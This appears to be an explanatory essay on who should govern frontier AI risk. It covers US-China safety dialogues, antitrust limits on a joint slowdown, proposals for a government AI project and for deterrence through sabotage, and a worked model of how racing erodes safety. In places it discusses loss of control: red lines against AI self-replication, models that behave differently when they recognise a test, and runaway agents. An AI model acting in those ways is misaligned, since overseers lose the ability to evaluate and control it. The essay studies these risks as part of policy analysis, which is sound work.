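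### What scientists' meetings have achieved

Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments in proposing limits on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao, a winner of computer science's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The two governments have not adopted these red lines as binding rules between them.

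The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It had discussed military AI for five years before the Lima statement and may have contributed to it, though outsiders can't tell how much. It has also produced a shared glossary of AI terms, a modest achievement that could help officials who need to agree on what counts as an "incident".

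The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, are a precedent for modest meetings that turned out to matter. They let American and Soviet scientists discuss how to detect nuclear tests, and historians credit them with helping to prepare the test ban of 1963. For AI, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggests exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to examine models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such knowledge makes a rival's models safer without making them much more powerful, so a government gives up little by sharing it. Chan thinks unofficial contact can't replace the official dialogue, because Chinese participants need a sign of approval from senior leaders.

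### Whether rival firms may agree to slow down

American laboratories could in principle slow down together without waiting for either government. An example with invented numbers shows why they would need an agreement. Two firms can each spend three more months testing a model or release it immediately. The table shows their yearly profits in billions of dollars, minus the expected cost of accidents.

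| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| Firm A rushes | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn 8, although each would earn 9 if it could trust the other to test.

An agreement to test would solve the problem, but American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay keeps better products from customers. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,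 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

Altman is right about much ordinary safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results without a waiver. A firm may also decide on its own to move slowly and say so publicly, so the subscribers would need to show that the companies had agreed on something. But Amodei has reason to worry about a joint delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Laboratories that agreed on a common release date could expect a similar ruling.

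The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. One model comes from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. This removed much of the doubt without changing the law. Similar guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and accident reports. It might not protect a promise to delay, since private customers can sue even when regulators do not.

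The experts had good reason to be cautious, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or set a standard that keeps smaller competitors out. An antitrust waiver would be safer for the public if it covered only agreements on dangerous abilities and required officials to be present and the text to be published. Under those conditions, a joint delay would probably reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because each firm would have time to test without falling behind its rivals.

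American firms lead the best Chinese open-weight models by about four to seven months. If the American firms paused for three months and Chinese developers did not, that lead could shrink to between one and four months. The American firms could accept such a loss once, perhaps twice. Any longer slowdown would need Chinese developers to join, so the governments would still have to talk even if the antitrust dispute were settled.

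### Open markets and binding promises

People who think commerce helps keep the peace can cite the 2026 dialogue, which trade officials started after security officials and diplomats had met only once, in Geneva. Trade gives both governments a reason to keep meeting and to avoid a war. But the companies are divided. Nvidia wants an open Chinese market and Anthropic does not, yet Anthropic asked the Security Council for verified agreements. Open markets make it easier for governments to hold talks, but whether a firm wants open markets is a poor guide to whether it wants the talks to set limits.

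The other common claim is that only states can make binding, verified commitments. States do have powers that firms lack. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, about 2,700 in all, and no company could promise what an army will do. But China and the United States have not made binding, verified commitments on AI. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable model yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

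Promises by firms have also been weak. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu and 15 other companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments. Two years later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Firms can sign contracts and admit auditors, but an American lab would have little chance of enforcing a safety contract against a Chinese lab if either government objected.

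So far, states have made binding rules mainly for domestic firms, as California and the European Union have done. Washington and Beijing could likewise require their own developers to report a runaway agent within hours, which would improve the incident channel without either government inspecting the other. Both have a lasting interest in avoiding an unintended war, so their support for the channel is more dependable than any company's. But they have an equally lasting interest in hiding what their best models can do, which will make them reluctant to send the most important warnings.

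## The general arguments for relying on states, on firms or on neither

Luck and personality affected most of the disputes described so far. For example, a chance remark by Amazon's chief executive led to the order against Fable 5, and a different defence secretary might not have blacklisted Anthropic. Several writers instead base their arguments on lasting incentives. Some want states to control the most dangerous AI, and some expect customers to pay for safety. Others think both security agencies and firms will neglect safety unless independent institutions stop them.

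### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that start-ups could not safely build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. His argument has four premises:

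1. Superintelligence would decide the balance of military power, so China would try extremely hard to steal it.
2. Only a government could protect the weights from such an effort, because this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres.
3. Competing start-ups would rush, but a merged project with a clear lead could spend some of it on safety.
4. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders already restrain governments that have terrible weapons, while nothing comparable restrains a chief executive.

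The premise about security has good support, since RAND also thought that stopping the most capable states would probably require government help. But a government can help guard a laboratory without running it, and even with that help the laboratory may not be secure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call security against another superpower implausible. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send their talent abroad. They would settle for keeping out terrorists and stopping insiders who want to leak weights on principle.

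The premise about rushing assumes that officials would be more patient than executives. Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety tests look ambiguous. Its leaders consider a three-month delay, then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits he is "not confident" that a government would handle this well. Officials who had justified the project as a race against China would find a delay especially hard to defend.

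States also don't always use the powers that only they have. BIS could have refused to let Chinese companies buy advanced chips, but it approved the sale of almost 880,000. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued that the chip controls failed and that the two countries should negotiate over AI safety instead, according to The Wire China. "Failed" seems too strong, given the delays at Chinese laboratories, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires much tighter controls than these have been.

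The premise about restraint is the riskiest to rely on, because a single project would put the most powerful AI and the army under the same command. The United States dropped atomic bombs only while no other country had them, a point made in an interview with Mallaby published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, proposing a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid training a new model. It would also let technical staff, as well as leaders, order an emergency pause. These checks would make a government project much safer, but security agencies have little reason to ask for them.

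Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in his forecast. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he released the essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's prediction of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI's progress since then has made the timeline more believable, but by early December 2026 the US government had not merged the laboratories.

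### Deterrence through sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want states to lead, but they think an American project to dominate AI would provoke an attack. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, when the paper came out.

A state that builds superintelligence may have its rivals at its mercy, or it may lose control of the system and everyone may die. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is much easier than defence. Spies could tamper with training to spoil the model, hackers could disable a data centre's cooling, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the building. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual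 assured destruction of the nuclear age, and expect fear of it to discourage bids for dominance. States would also track AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them from terrorists, and could agree to ban the publication of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The threat works only if a state can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Data centres that serve customers can also train frontier models, and Kaplan's figures suggest training one need not take an extraordinary number of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. Without inspections, a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

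Covert sabotage is also poorly suited to deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it partly because training often goes wrong anyway, which hides the attacker's work. But sabotage can't deter a government that takes it for an ordinary bug. A government may also blame a real bug on sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival.

### Whether the arms-race argument lowers standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that treating AI as an arms race makes even the armed forces less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with the principle that engineers should measure a risk, but in a democracy society should decide how much of it to accept. The principle comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later pioneered risk analysis. He suggested,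 for instance, that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year.

Society has not set any such limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers and AI-safety groups have therefore substituted their own vaguer standards and cited competition with China as a reason to hurry. The armed forces then adopt models that have not passed the tests they would demand of other equipment. An enemy can exploit these models' weaknesses, so hurrying harms national security, which was the reason given for it.

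The older standards can be very demanding. Engineers grade safety systems on a four-level scale, and at the strictest level a system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's new classifier succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, which would guarantee only the second-lowest level.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this argument. Officials wanted the company to drop a limit on autonomous weapons that it defended partly on reliability grounds. An appeals court then accepted Claude's refusals as part of the case for blacklisting Anthropic. But Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry need not lower standards. Security officials also forced Fable 5 offline within days of its release. They seem to demand more caution when an enemy might use a model and less when they want to use it themselves.

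Khlaaf and Myers West are most convincing about systems with a definite purpose, such as software that picks targets. Their advice to test a system for its intended use is harder to apply to a model that millions of people can use for almost anything. General tests of ability, which they criticise, gave useful evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits.

### A model of the race

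In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition can erode safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, *c*, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

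| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| Another team's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1, µ is also 1, and neither team knows how able either one is. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.50. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. Each team's expected payoff is now half what it would have been if both had taken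 full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The two are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. A larger µ makes the race safer because winning depends more on ability and less on cutting safety.

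Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With µ set at 1, the formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Knowing each other's abilities also adds danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If teams know only their own abilities, the weak ones take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

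This result seems to count against the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues want between rival states. But inspectors could also check a rival's precautions, which teams in the model cannot do. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can obstruct the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

### Rival states and rival firms

When no team knows its own ability or its rivals', the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five firms with an enmity of 0.4 face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and so do two national projects with an enmity of 1. Merging five firms into two national projects would therefore reduce the danger only if the states' enmity was less than two and a half times the firms'.

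Enmity is probably higher between states than between firms. If Anthropic beat OpenAI, OpenAI's staff could find other jobs, but officials may fear that a rival state's victory would mean permanent subjection. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI. Someone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory has an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not model.

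But this difference is not fixed. A firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race has little financial reason to prefer a rival's success to a disaster, because either would ruin it. Hostile states can also cooperate when they share a danger, as the United States and Russia did to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Chip controls may slow one competitor but make it more hostile, so their overall effect in such a race is uncertain.

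In practice the races overlap. Ferguson (2026) describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both barely controlled. A national project might end the race among companies within one country but make the race between the superpowers more hostile.

The model also assumes that there is one winner and that coming second has no value. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes that there is a single finish line and argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance. If that is right, teams have less reason to gamble on winning. The model leaves out misuse, war, laws that set a minimum level of safety, theft that can wipe out a lead, and small accidents from which teams might learn. It counts only the teams' own payoffs, so harm to anyone else does not affect their choices. It also treats precautions purely as a handicap, although some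 customers might pay more for a carefully made product.

### Customers who will pay for reliability

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), written by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines when commerce would reward safety. The argument for relying on customers has three premises: developers build what their most profitable customers want, those customers want reliable AI because they suffer when it fails, and they can tell which products are safer. If all three hold, developers have to compete on safety as well as ability.

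The report considers four kinds of customer and expects them to want quite different things:

| Market | Demand for safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Strong, especially in regulated industries | Buyers struggle to compare products |
| Consumers | Weak | They rarely bear the wider harm or understand the risks |
| Governments | Very strong on reliability | They may want safeguards against misuse removed |
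| The developer itself | Uncertain | Fewer people can misuse the model, but outsiders cannot examine it |

CNAS is therefore most hopeful about a future in which businesses are the largest market. People in the industry generally expect this, and businesses already provide most of Anthropic's revenue. But in the surveys that CNAS cites, only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI. Businesses that cannot judge a product's safety may buy a riskier one than they intended or buy nothing.

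The number of sellers also matters. A single dominant company could restrict access to dangerous models and give safety research time to keep up, but society would depend on it so heavily that a government could hardly regulate it. With many sellers, no company would have that much power, but nobody could keep dangerous models from criminals, and each seller would be tempted to save money on safeguards. CNAS cites estimates that safeguards take 5 to 16 per cent of the computing cost of running leading models, which would be $500 million to $1.6 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion on that computing.

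Gertz and Kilcrease of CNAS think the most likely outcome lies between these extremes, in a market with a few strong competitors. Customers could leave a company that abused its position, and officials could negotiate with a small group of companies. That market would still be dangerous if the companies raced, as they do in the model. Gertz and Kilcrease are exploring scenarios and do not claim that any market structure directly causes better or worse security.

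A more basic problem is that customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank wants an AI model that handles its accounts correctly, but gains little if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a virus. It may even object to safeguards against misuse if they block its own harmless requests, as Fable 5's safeguards did for programmers. Commerce is therefore likely to produce reliable models sooner than models that are hard to misuse. Reliability helps prevent catastrophe if it means AI agents stay under control, but a model that always obeys is also more useful to a criminal.

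CNAS proposes narrowing the gap by clarifying who is legally liable when AI causes harm, supporting insurance and independent certification, and setting strict safety standards for government purchases. It would also require developers to report severe dangers to CAISI, even in models they never sell. If premiums rose with the danger, insurance would give a company a reason to prevent harm to strangers. But some large insurers are excluding AI from their general policies because they cannot estimate the risk. These remedies also depend on public rules, so customers cannot narrow the gap alone.

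### Harm to everyone else

Others argue that neither firms nor security agencies will give enough weight to harm to outsiders. Firms spend too little on preventing it, as they do on protecting model weights. Security agencies care much less about losses abroad than at home, and may even want to inflict some on a rival. Both can also keep evidence of harm secret. Those who hold this view conclude that legislatures, courts or independent auditors must be able to refuse what firms and agencies want.

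According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. With today's population of about eight billion, that chance of killing everyone equals 24,000 expected deaths, and a 10 per cent chance equals 800 million. An American official who counted only Americans would count about 34 million of those 800 million. A firm that counted only its own losses would treat the disaster as no worse than any other bankruptcy.

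Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) uses the term "mutual capture" for Washington's dependence on a few companies that answer to shareholders. The US government's share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China fits this description. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, because developers have a stake in the decision.

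The main objection is that independent institutions may lack the knowledge and power to do this. Mathias Risse of Harvard University warns that a regulator cannot fully steer systems it does not build. Europe has ambitious rules but depends heavily on foreign AI. Courts are also slow. The government imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models within 18 days, whereas the lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklist had lasted more than eight months by mid-November and produced opposite rulings. Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them, and no American law can make a Chinese laboratory slow down.

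These are good reasons to give regulators technical staff, access to secret evidence and the power to act quickly, but they do not show that firms or security agencies would protect outsiders without regulators. Even independent institutions rely on a state to enforce their decisions, so the practical choice is which parts of the state should be able to overrule the others.

Several proposals try to combine public and private strengths. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay on the "AI trilemma", Mallaby argues that American policymakers must encourage innovation, prevent a national-security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public, and that piecemeal measures will not be enough. Ben Buchanan, who shaped President Biden's AI strategy, and Tantum Collins have called for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the US government, according to *Foreign Affairs*. A Hoover Institution paper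 (2024) proposes that private innovators work with a coalition of allied governments on common defences, since each country will otherwise put its own interests first. Such a coalition would take more people's safety into account than one government does, though it would still leave out China. A bargain between one government and its leading companies could turn into mutual capture unless an outsider could inspect the terms and block a dangerous deal.
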